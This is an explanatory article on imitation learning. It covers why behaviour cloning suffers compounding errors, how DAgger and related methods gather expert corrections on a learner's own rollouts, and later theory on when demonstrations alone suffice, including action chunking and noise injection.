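# Letting a learning system act before it is reliable: on-policy data, error correction and partial autonomy

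## Why some errors show up only when the learner acts

Imitation learning methods teach a machine a task by showing it how a competent person does it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that people can often demonstrate a skill that they could not write down as a program. A well-known weakness is that recordings of competent people contain little about recovering from mistakes, because those people rarely got into trouble. A machine that has learned only from such recordings will still make mistakes and end up in situations that the recordings do not cover. The surest way to find out what it does in those situations is to let it act, so its makers have to give some freedom to a system they know is unreliable. People who build robots, self-driving cars and language models (programs that generate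 text) have all had to decide how much freedom to give and who should be able to take it back.

### A car that has only seen good driving

Suppose engineers want a car to learn to steer from camera images. A person drives it for some hours while a computer records the camera image and the steering wheel angle many times a second. The engineers then train a neural network on the recording so that, for each image, it outputs an angle close to the one the driver chose. The network is a *policy*, a rule for choosing a system's next action from what it observes. The driver, whose actions serve as the correct answers, is the *expert*, and the policy in training is the *learner*. Training on recorded expert actions, with no further interaction, is *behaviour cloning*. When the engineers let the network drive a route from start to finish, that run is a *rollout*.

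Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a car like this in the late 1980s. His system, ALVINN, steered a modified Chevy van using a network with only five units between its input and its output. It learned in about five minutes while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, and could then steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained only on a person's driving never gets an example of steering back from the side, because the person drives down the centre of the road. A generation later, a team at NVIDIA faced the same problem with 72 hours of driving data and a network with 27 million connections. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wrote in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that data from the human driver alone was not enough, because the car would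 slowly drift off the road.

The drift happens in small steps. On a bend, the network's steering angle is slightly off, and the car ends up half a metre to the right of where the driver would have been. The camera now shows the kerb closer than in almost any training image, so the network's next angle is likely to be worse, and the car moves closer still. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets when it acts (robotics textbooks often call it covariate shift). *Compounding error* occurs when one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, where further mistakes are more likely.

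The car lacks data from the side of the road, particularly from the places its own errors lead to. *On-policy data* come from situations reached by the current version of the policy in training. *Off-policy data* come from situations reached by someone else: the expert, another model, or an older version of the same policy. The distinction concerns who got the car into the situation, and *PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, warns against confusing this with who supplies the right answer. If the network drives towards the kerb and a human expert later marks the angle it should have chosen, the data are on-policy even though the expert supplied every answer.

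The standard test in machine learning, which trains on part of a recording and checks predictions on the rest, can miss this problem. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a steering policy for a racing video game that passed this test. Its errors on the unseen frames were close to its errors on the training frames, and a simple linear predictor was adequate. But when the policy drove, it left the road three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recorded driving fixed this. The test frames came from the same driver in the same part of the road, so they could not show what the policy did elsewhere. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends full-task rollouts in addition to checks on recorded data.

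Bagnell doubts that having the driver record everything, kerbs included, would work. The set of possible images is very large, and a learner of limited capacity may be unable to do well on all of them at once. It can reasonably be expected to do well on the situations that actually come up, but those depend on what the learner does.

### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in the paper that introduced DAgger, an algorithm for collecting an expert's corrections on the learner's own rollouts. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

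J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

Here T is the number of decisions in a run, and e (not Euler's number) is the small probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. For the car, a step might cost 1 when the car is off the road and 0 otherwise.

A learner that errs with probability e at each of T steps in situations the expert could reach can accumulate a total loss of T²e, rather than Te, because its measured error rate may not hold after its first mistake. Until then, the learner has agreed with the expert at every step, so it is still in a situation the expert could have reached and the measured rate applies. The chance that the first mistake falls at a given step is at most the error rate at that step, so the chance of any mistake during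 the run is at most Te. After that mistake, the learner in the worst case incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected total loss is therefore at most Te times T, or T²e.

With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, Te is 0.1 and T²e is 10. The extra loss reaches 10 only if all the error is concentrated in the first decision, which then has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and causing loss at all 100 steps. If the error is spread evenly, the first mistake typically comes halfway through and the extra loss is about half as large. Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem in which the full T²e term appears, so no better guarantee holds for cloning in general.

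A second example, which Ross and colleagues take from work by Matti Kääriäinen, is a program that outputs a sequence of yes-or-no labels and uses each label as an input when it predicts the next. Such a program might keep a log of whether a lamp is on. At each moment it reads its last entry, checks whether someone has just pressed the switch, and writes a new entry. During training, the last entry was always correct, and the program made a mistake at one moment in a thousand. In use, the last entry is the program's own prediction, so one mistake makes every later entry wrong until a second mistake happens to make them right again.

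The arithmetic is short. Let p(t) be the probability that entry t is wrong. An entry is wrong if the previous one was wrong and the program makes no new error, or if the previous one was right and it does make one:

p(t) = p(t−1)(1 − e) + (1 − p(t−1))e

Starting from a correct entry, this gives p(t) = (1 − (1 − 2e)^t)/2. Adding up the first T of these probabilities gives the expected number of mistakes:

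T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2

For T = 100 and e = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7. It would be 0.1 if errors did not propagate, so feeding the program its own output multiplies the mistakes by 47. The hundredth entry is wrong about 9% of the time, even though the program still watches the switch as accurately as it did at the start.

This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because a learner can make at most T mistakes in T steps. According to a comment under *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, the formula is roughly T²e/2 for short sequences and approaches T/2 for long ones, where errors begin to cancel. At 1,000 steps the lamp program makes about 284 mistakes, compared with the bound of 1,000.

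Error that grows with the square of T is the worst case, and not every task will reach it. The lamp program cannot detect that its log is upside down, whereas a car near the kerb can detect the kerb. Bagnell suggests treating T as the length of time over which any one mistake can propagate, which may be far shorter than the whole drive. A related idea is *recoverability*, meaning how little harm a single wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Later theory has found conditions under which cloning avoids the squared growth altogether. The worst case is still a standard starting point, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) states it in the same form for language models that carry out tasks in many steps.

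### Corrections need mistakes

To teach a car to steer back from the kerb, the training data must include images taken near the kerb, paired with the correct steering angles. Rollouts supply exactly the images that matter, because they record the situations the learner's own errors lead to. But collecting these images means letting the car head for the kerb, and the policy drives worst early in training, when it has the most to learn from its own runs.

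*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that when a simulated humanoid was learning to walk, the policies DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the supervisor. A fall in a simulator does no damage, but the paper warns that visiting such states on a physical robot may be dangerous.

Engineers have therefore tried to manufacture the missing data. Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or up to 6 degrees askew. It then computed a steering direction to correct each displacement. Bojarski and colleagues mounted extra cameras to the left and right and labelled the off-centre images with a steering angle that would bring the car back within two seconds. The DART method randomly disturbs the supervisor's controls, so the supervisor has to demonstrate recoveries. The disturbances reduced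 the supervisor's reward on the humanoid by only 5%. On the simulated walking tasks, the finished policies did as well as DAgger's, which is strong evidence in favour of such substitutes.

All of these methods depend on a guess about which errors the learner will make. Laskey and colleagues call their version of this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the disturbances should resemble the finished policy's errors, which are unknown until the data have been collected and the policy trained. They therefore train a provisional policy, estimate its errors on the supervisor's demonstrations, adjust the disturbances and repeat. This works best when the errors are of a foreseeable type, such as sideways drift. ALVINN also made an error that was not foreseeable. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, Pomerleau found that the van drove well in one direction but swerved from side to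 side in the other. The network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was on the left when the van drove back. A recording made in the opposite direction might well have prevented this, but it took the failed drive to show that one was needed.

### What letting it act can mean

How much harm a mistake does depends on what the system's actions can affect. The least risky systems only produce output for a person to read. One test by Ross and colleagues used such a system, a program that read handwritten words and used its guess at one letter to help guess the next. A language model writing an answer works similarly, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Errors can compound within the text, but on-policy data are easy to collect because generating more takes only computing time. A wrong answer causes harm outside the text only if a reader believes it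 and acts on it, as readers sometimes do.

A system can also act in a simulator, or in a sandbox, a computing environment where software can run commands without affecting anything outside it. In both, the system's actions change the situations it faces next, but their effects stay inside the environment. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator from recorded video, altering each frame to show the road from wherever the network had steered the virtual car. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an *intervention*, which is when a supervisor takes over from the policy, and put the car back.

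Simulated practice can teach a learner a great deal, but errors that depend on details the simulator gets wrong can persist however much the learner practises there. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, judged on-policy training on real roads to be costly and impractical. They instead trained a steering policy in simulators derived from real driving data, then deployed it in a real driver-assistance system. They report flaws in both kinds of simulator. In the one that redraws recorded images from a new viewpoint, other cars do not react when the simulated car swerves towards them. The images also grow more distorted as the car leaves the recorded path, and the policy learned to use the distortions, which are absent on real roads, as a clue to the right action. The second simulator, a neural network that generates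 the video itself, avoids some of these problems, but when told to move the car half a metre sideways, it moved it somewhat less.

When a system learns by acting in the world, it practises under the conditions in which it will be used, but its mistakes have real consequences. How serious these are varies a good deal. DAVE, a forerunner of NVIDIA's car, was a small radio-controlled vehicle that crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings, which was little more than a nuisance. Bojarski and colleagues let a network steer a full-sized car on public roads in New Jersey only after the network had done well in simulation. On a typical drive it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. This is an example of *partial autonomy*, which is permission to act that is limited in time, place, kind of action or number of users, or that a supervisor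 can revoke. On ten miles of the Garden State Parkway, nobody had to take over from the network, so that stretch yielded no human corrections for it to learn from.

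## The DAgger algorithm and its first experiments

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner reaches while acting, including those the learner handles well. The next version of the policy trains on all of these answers. By contrast, a safety driver who takes over only in an emergency leaves no record of how she would have steered the rest of the time.

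### One round, step by step

Ross and colleagues begin with an ordinary demonstration and train a first policy on it, which is plain behaviour cloning. Each later round has four steps:

1. Roll out a mixture of the expert and the current learner. At each decision, the expert's action takes effect with probability beta, and the learner's with probability 1 − beta.
2. Record the expert's action for every situation along the way, whichever of the two was in control.
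3. Add these pairs of situation and expert action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then return to step 1, usually with a smaller beta.

After the last round, the engineers test the policies from all the rounds and keep the best one.

Suppose the network is driving alone in the second round and drifts towards the kerb. The expert turns her wheel to the left, but the wheel only records her steering, so the car keeps drifting. The computer stores each image of the approaching kerb together with her steering angle. The next network trains on those images and may get past that spot but make a different mistake further along, which the next rollout will capture. Engineers now use much the same loop to train language models that carry out tasks in many steps.

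Bagnell explains that keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting what it learned earlier. It also makes training more stable, because a policy trained only on the latest round could fix one fault and bring back another. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, recommend training on data from earlier policies to prevent this instability.

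DAgger grew out of two methods that Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010. Forward training uses a separate policy for each step of the task. The expert's opening decisions train the policy for step one. That policy then makes the first decision of each new run, the expert takes over, and her next decision trains the policy for step two. Each policy is trained on the situations it will meet, but a drive of 10,000 decisions needs 10,000 policies, and the engineers cannot stop until they have trained them all. SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert in full control and, in each round, hands a share of her decisions to a newly trained policy. The finished system picks one of these policies at random at every step, and its behaviour can be unstable because some are worse than others. DAgger instead produces a single policy that always responds to the same situation in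 the same way.

### Beta as a dial for autonomy

Beta sets how often the expert acts in place of the learner. At 1, the expert makes every decision and the data are the same as in behaviour cloning, while at 0 the learner makes every decision and the expert only labels the states it visits. Ross and colleagues typically start at 1, since there is no trained policy yet. They then either drop beta to 0 in the second round or shrink it by a constant factor each round, for instance by half. The case for shrinking it slowly is that early policies make mistakes that lead them to states later policies will never visit, and labels from those states are largely wasted.

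The expert's help also hides the learner's mistakes. With beta at 0.05, the learner makes every decision itself in only about one of every 170 runs of 100 decisions. In the other runs the expert makes at least one decision, which may change everything that follows. Ross and colleagues prove a limit on how far the situations reached by the mixture can differ from those the learner would reach alone. The limit is proportional to T times beta, where T is the number of decisions in a run, and it is informative only when beta is below 1/T. For a run of 100 decisions, the expert must therefore make fewer than one decision in a hundred, on average, for the limit to be informative.

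DAgger's guarantee therefore requires the average of beta over all rounds to fall to zero as rounds are added. The proof uses the learner's average performance over the rounds, so a few heavily assisted rounds at the start matter less and less. If beta halves each round, its average is 0.1 over 20 rounds and 0.01 over 200. If beta stayed at 0.5, the policy could look good throughout training and still fail as soon as it had to act without the expert.

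Randomly switching control between the expert and the learned policy is also awkward on a physical machine. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching makes the system oscillate, so people find it hard to give useful corrections.

### What the guarantee promises

Ross and colleagues first prove a general fact about any learner:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

J and T mean the same as in the bound for cloning, but e is now the learner's error rate averaged over the situations it reaches itself, not those the expert reaches. The new quantity, u, measures recoverability as the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes it.

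The proof hands control from the expert to the learner one decision at a time. In one run, for example, the learner makes the first 40 decisions and the expert makes the rest. In the next, the learner makes the first 41, so the two runs differ only in who makes decision 41. The cost rises by at most u if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and otherwise stays the same. Fully replacing the expert with the learner takes T such changes. Each adds at most u times the learner's error rate at that step, so together they add at most uTe.

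With 100 decisions, an error rate of one in a thousand and a u of 3, DAgger's extra cost is at most 0.3. The worst case for cloning, with the same T and e, was 10. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because the learner's own situations may be harder than the expert's, which could raise e.

The inequality is useful only if we can find a policy with a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. To find one, Ross and colleagues draw on online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly makes a choice and sees how well it did, with no guarantee that the next test will resemble the last. The program's regret is the gap between its average loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight. With a no-regret method, this gap shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, even if an opponent picks the tests.

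In each round of DAgger, the learner chooses a policy, which is judged by how often it disagrees with the expert in the situations it has just reached. Suppose some fixed policy could agree with the expert 99% of the time across the data from all the rounds. A no-regret learner's policies, each tested in the situations it reaches, must then come close to 99% on average. At least one of them must do as well as that average, so it agrees with the expert nearly 99% of the time in the situations it reaches. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method under certain conditions. Osa and colleagues point out that other no-regret methods carry the same guarantee, including gradient descent, which adjusts the policy a little after each new batch of data and often takes less computation than training afresh.

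The guarantee is worth little if no policy of the chosen type can fit everything in the collection, because e is then large. According to Bagnell, either the learning problem becomes too hard or one of the rounds, not necessarily the last, produces a good policy. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which roughly means that the learner's error, plotted against its adjustable numbers, forms a bowl with one lowest point. Linear formulas can meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not. Bagnell reports that the approach works remarkably well even where the condition fails, so the case for using DAgger with neural networks is mainly empirical.

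### When one mistake cannot be undone

DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on u staying small as T grows. If the expert can steer the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u is the cost of those few steps, however long the drive. On a mountain road, one turn of the wheel can send the car over the edge, and the expert cannot then recover. Every remaining step has a cost of 1, so u can be as large as T, and the bound uTe becomes T²e, the same as for cloning. Because u is a maximum over everything the learner might do in the situations it reaches, a single such place on the route can make u this large.

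Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Guide Your Learner* that this is a serious practical limit, because the condition holds only if every wrong action does little damage, and settings where safety matters often violate it. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) later proved that when mistakes are easy to recover from, a variant of DAgger does beat cloning if the engineers pay for each label separately.

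Ross and Bagnell described another weakness in their 2014 paper. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, whatever its consequences. Once a car has gone over a cliff, for example, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a low error rate for the rest of the run, and DAgger might learn it.

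Ross and Bagnell's remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains the learner on the consequences of actions. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes the run. The training example records the total penalty for the rest of the run. Actions from which even the expert cannot recover get very high penalties, so the learner is trained to avoid them. Each example takes a whole run, whereas DAgger gets one from every decision, so they suggest using DAgger first and AggreVaTe for refinement. Unless the expert can estimate the penalty in advance, the learner also has to take an action to find out how bad it is, which would be dangerous on a real mountain road.

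AggreVaTe can fail too, if the expert is much more skilled than the learner can become. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert handles the short road easily, so the recorded costs are lower for that road. The learner therefore takes it and eventually falls, although it could have managed the long one.

### Two video games and a handwriting test

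The 2011 experiments compared DAgger with behaviour cloning and SMILe. Two of them also included SEARN, an older method by Hal Daumé III and colleagues that, like SMILe, mixes policies at random. All the learners were linear, which kept the experiments close to the theory.

Ross and colleagues used a track in the racing game Super Tux Kart that floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. The learner turned a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels into a steering command five times a second. A human player supplied the correct joystick positions. One lap produced about 1,000 data points, or a little over three minutes of driving. DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 rounds, with one lap per round.

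In this game, more recorded driving never fixed the cloned policy, because the human player's laps were nearly all alike. SMILe's policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because some of its random choices were bad. DAgger, with beta at 0 from the second round on, almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, which is roughly 50 minutes of labelled driving. The proof requires far more rounds. With only a few runs per round, the number grows with the square of uT, which is about a million for 1,000 decisions even if u is only 1.

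Whenever the kart fell off the track, the game returned it to the centre and the lap continued, so even the most serious mistake caused little more than a moment's delay. A real car that fell off a similar road could not have continued.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which could simulate the results of future moves exactly. Labeling therefore required only computing time, and each of the 20 rounds produced 5,000 labels. The learner saw only features of the screen and had to decide five times a second which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues scored it by the distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages, which averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

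The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right beside one. Adding more recordings again did not help. With every method that let the learner act, the policy eventually learned to get Mario unstuck. DAgger did best, scoring 3,030 when beta halved each round and 2,980 when the learner took over completely in the second round.

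Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, early policies got stuck and filled the dataset with near-identical examples. A stage lasted up to 60 seconds, so a policy could make 300 decisions while stuck at the same wall. An occasional move by the expert freed Mario and let the learner reach new parts of the stage. But this raised the score by only 50 units, under 2%, and too much help was worse than none. When beta shrank by only a tenth each round, the expert was still making about 14% of the decisions in the last round. Learning was much slower, and the scores were still rising when the experiment ended.

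The handwriting program used its guess for each letter to help read the next. Its dataset held about 6,600 words, or 52,000 letters, and included the correct spellings. These served as the expert, so DAgger needed no new labels. A program that read each letter separately got 82% right. One that was always given the correct previous letter during training got 83.6%, and training with DAgger on the program's own guesses raised this to 85.5%.

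In the letter-reading task, DAgger removed a little over a tenth of the remaining errors, a modest gain compared with its success in the kart game. A wrong guess does limited damage because the program can still read the image of the next letter, and the previous guess supplied only 26 of its 154 input features. When errors barely spread, cloning already does fairly well, which leaves fewer errors for on-policy data to correct.

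The mistakes in these experiments were harmless. The karts and Marios started again, and the misread letters affected only a test score. Nobody had to decide whether the learner was safe enough to act, and nobody had to stand ready to stop it.

### The same algorithm on a real drone

That changed when Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to dodge trees. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while the policy moved it left or right. Outdoors, a light tether restrained it. A human pilot moved a joystick that recorded his commands but did not control the drone.

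The pilot found it hard to give the right commands when the drone didn't respond to them. He could tell which way to turn but not how sharply, and he tended to turn too far. The learner's performance could degrade quickly once it began to copy him. The team added a line to his screen showing roughly where his command would have sent the drone. They also let him label recordings played back at a third of normal speed, because in real time he often reacted late to unexpected turns.

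After three rounds of training, the drone avoided every obstacle in 11 indoor practice layouts of artificial trees. Outdoors, it flew about 50 metres between failures in a sparsely wooded park, where the pilot had flown more than 220 metres without hitting a tree. In denser forest, the drone averaged about 40 metres and the pilot about 80. The drone's performance there dipped slightly in the second round before improving in the third, which can happen because the guarantee does not ensure steady progress.

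In the park, 29% of the failures came from the camera's narrow field of view. The drone would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, then swing sideways into it while avoiding another. Better labels would not have prevented these crashes, because the policy had hardly any memory of what it had seen and the current image did not show a tree outside the frame.

The pilot could also take over or force an emergency landing, which unmodified DAgger does not allow for. His interventions prevented many crashes but cut short the runs in which the learner was doing worst, so the training data covered only situations he considered safe enough to continue. The team argues that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within that safe region.

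## When expert demonstrations are enough

The T²e bound takes the learner's error rate as given. An engineer deciding whether to let a car drift towards the kerb needs to know how many more demonstrations a longer task requires, and whether on-policy data would reduce that number. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that for a large class of problems the number grows in proportion to T rather than T², and that asking the expert about the learner's own rollouts cannot improve on this in general.

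### Counting whole runs instead of steps

Their main result concerns a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same situation. It assumes *realizability*, meaning that some setting of the weights in the learner's network would reproduce the expert exactly. The learner must also share parameters across time steps, using the same weights to choose every action, as nearly all neural networks do.

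In a simplified version of the argument, the engineers have 200 demonstrations and 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. They discard every candidate that disagrees with the expert anywhere in the demonstrations. A candidate that would disagree at some point in 5% of runs survives all 200 with probability 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. Even if all 999 wrong candidates were this bad, the chance that any survived would be under 4%, regardless of the length of a run.

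The resulting policy therefore very probably agrees with the expert from start to finish in at least 95% of the expert's runs. The same holds when the policy chooses the actions itself, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. In the other 5%, it loses at most 1 per step, so its expected extra loss over T decisions is at most 0.05T, or 5 for 100 decisions and 50 for 1,000.

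The older calculation uses only the error rate per step. If the policy errs at every step of its bad runs, that rate could be as high as 5%, which makes T²e 500 even though the task's maximum loss is 100. Errors would cause a loss on the scale of T²e only if they were spread thinly over many runs, and the 200 demonstrations would almost certainly have exposed such a policy.

Real networks rarely fit their data perfectly, so Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which is already standard for language models. At each step it charges the policy the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, the charges measure how probable the policy made the whole run. With N candidates, n demonstrations and a permitted failure probability d, the guarantee is

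J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + 8T log(2N/d)/n

If a run is scored only once, as a success or a failure, the T also disappears. For networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, a measure of complexity replaces log N.

Foster and colleagues tested this on Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks to the right, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. As runs got longer, the cloned policy's shortfall barely changed in Walker2d. It shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more data. In a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Longer strings need a more complicated expert, so N is effectively larger.

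The expert in these experiments was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so realizability held by design. A human driver sees, remembers and anticipates things that a camera-fed network cannot, and the experiments do not show how well cloning works when the expert has such advantages.

### Why asking the expert may not help

On-policy corrections add nothing here because they cannot cover conditions that never occur during training. Suppose that one run in n takes place in snow, where the expert steers differently. After n runs, there is roughly a 37% chance that none took place in snow, whether the expert or the learner was driving. The learner may then lose 1 at every step of a snowy run, so the expected loss is proportional to T/n. Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound of this size for every method, interactive or not, using a problem with only two states and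 two actions.

Mistakes in that problem are easy to recover from, since the recoverability u (mu in their paper) is only 1. In this setting, DAgger's guarantee is proportional to uT/n and cloning's to T/n, so easy recovery doesn't give DAgger a better guarantee unless u is well below 1.

Interaction does help when the learner has a separate policy for each time step, as in forward training. Each policy must then learn its step separately, so log N grows with T and cloning's guarantee again grows as T², while DAgger's stays proportional to uT.

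Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, had already studied learners of this kind, which fill in a table with an entry for every state at every step. With S states and N demonstrations, the learner has a chance of up to about S/N at each step of being in a state the demonstrations never covered. In the worst case, it then guesses wrong and never recovers. With 10 states, 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the chance that it has gone off course reaches 10% by the end, and the expected loss is about 5. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the expected loss.

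They proved that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that acts for N runs and asks the expert about every state it visits. Such an algorithm still doesn't learn what the expert would do in states it never visited. In their worst case the learner cannot recover from a mistake, so the result does not conflict with DAgger's advantage where recovery is easy.

Knowing how actions change the situation, for instance from an accurate simulator, does help. The learner can use the simulator to plan its way back to the road without asking the expert again or putting a real car at risk. The same paper gives an algorithm that copies the expert wherever the demonstrations reach and, elsewhere, chooses actions that keep the learner's overall pattern of states close to the expert's. Its loss grows with T to the power 1.5. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in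 *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no algorithm can improve on that power in general.

### Steering angles are never exactly right

Discarding every candidate policy that disagrees with the expert works for button presses and words, but not for steering angles, because a learned angle is almost never exactly equal to the expert's. A policy that is always off by a thousandth of a degree disagrees at every step, yet it may drive well if such errors don't grow.

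Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that they can grow exponentially. A one-dimensional example, adapted from theirs, gives the idea. Let x be a machine's distance from its intended path and a the correction applied, with

next x = 1.1sx + a

The sign s is either +1 or −1. The expert knows which and keeps x at zero, so s can't be inferred from the demonstrations. Close to the path, a smooth policy behaves roughly like a = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the error by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on s. For any k, at least one of these factors is 1.1 or more in size. If s gives the larger factor, an error of 1 millimetre grows to at least about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. Asking the expert what to do at a single off-path position could reveal s.

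This machine is unstable, since errors grow if nobody corrects them. The more surprising theorem concerns stable systems, in which disturbances die away both on their own and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems of this kind in which the error still grows by at least 5% a step until it reaches a ceiling. Growth of 5% a step compounds to about 130-fold over 100 steps. The learner's own corrections cause the growth, because corrections that suit one possible machine destabilise another that looks identical in the demonstrations. The theorem covers simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on that situation.

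More elaborate policies can avoid that problem. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for unstable systems with enough dimensions, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid it. The error can double at every step, so an error of one in a million could reach full size in about 20 steps.

These examples were constructed as worst cases, and many real machines will tolerate errors better. But an engineer may not be able to tell which kind she has from the usual test on held-out demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on their stable example, its error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in rollouts rose. Random control inputs did better than any of the learned policies.

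### Committing to several actions at once

One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy makes one observation, outputs a short sequence of actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. Nearly all large robot policies now use it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that it prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, though they can still be fairly short. During a chunk the policy cannot react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them, and the system's stability has time to shrink them.

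Many robot arms satisfy the stability condition because the policy only sends target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action did not have the same effect. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal that lacks this stability.

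Researchers still disagree about why chunking works. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested it on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking. The human actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. In other settings, delay explained only part of the benefit. The rest seemed to come from averaging over many delays, much as combining several models is often more reliable than using one.

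Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a policy's actions and tracked them. The errors did not consistently shrink, either during the rest of the chunk or when the policy replanned from a new observation. Chunking clearly improves many robots, but an engineer who relies on the stability proof should first check that her robot is stable.

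### Disturbing the expert on purpose

For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread out enough around their usual path. Zhang and colleagues obtain that spread by adding random noise to the expert's controls, as DART does. When the expert steers two degrees left, the noise might make the car turn three, but the computer records the expert's two.

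DART also matches the noise to a provisional learner's errors, but Zhang and colleagues show that this is unnecessary for smooth systems. The noise and the learner's mistakes both reach the machine through its controls, so both push it furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. The expert therefore demonstrates the most recovery in those directions. The resulting bound on the learner's error grows linearly with T, not exponentially.

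The computer should record the intended action rather than the noisy one, because otherwise the learner copies the noise, which was catastrophic in the HalfCheetah tests. Some runs should also be undisturbed, because noise moves the average path and a learner trained only on noisy runs can miss what the expert does on the undisturbed path. With both precautions, a single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah, although the learner never acted during training.

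This is the strongest evidence that on-policy data can be replaced, but it comes from simulated bodies and experts that were computer policies. The proof assumes smooth motion, and a robot hand's motion is not smooth when it suddenly touches or drops something. Zhang and colleagues also note that uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous work. For example, a surgeon could not reasonably be asked to operate with randomly disturbed instruments.

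### Paying for one label at a time

Foster and colleagues count data in whole runs. That makes sense if the expert drives from start to finish, but an expert labelling a learner's rollout need not label all of it. Neighbouring camera images are nearly identical, so a learner may gain much less from 1,000 labels on one drive than from one label on each of 1,000 drives.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* builds a method called STAGGER on this observation. The learner carries out a run, the expert labels one randomly chosen moment from it, and the learner updates its policy before the next run. With m labels, the extra cost is at most proportional to uT/m. If a label given on request costs C times as much as one from an ordinary demonstration, the same budget covers Cm/T demonstrations, and cloning's bound is proportional to RT/(Cm), where R is the largest possible total cost of a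 run. STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. For a run of 1,000 steps with R = 1,000 and u = 10, R/u is 100, so requested labels could cost many times more than ordinary ones and STAGGER would still have the better guarantee.

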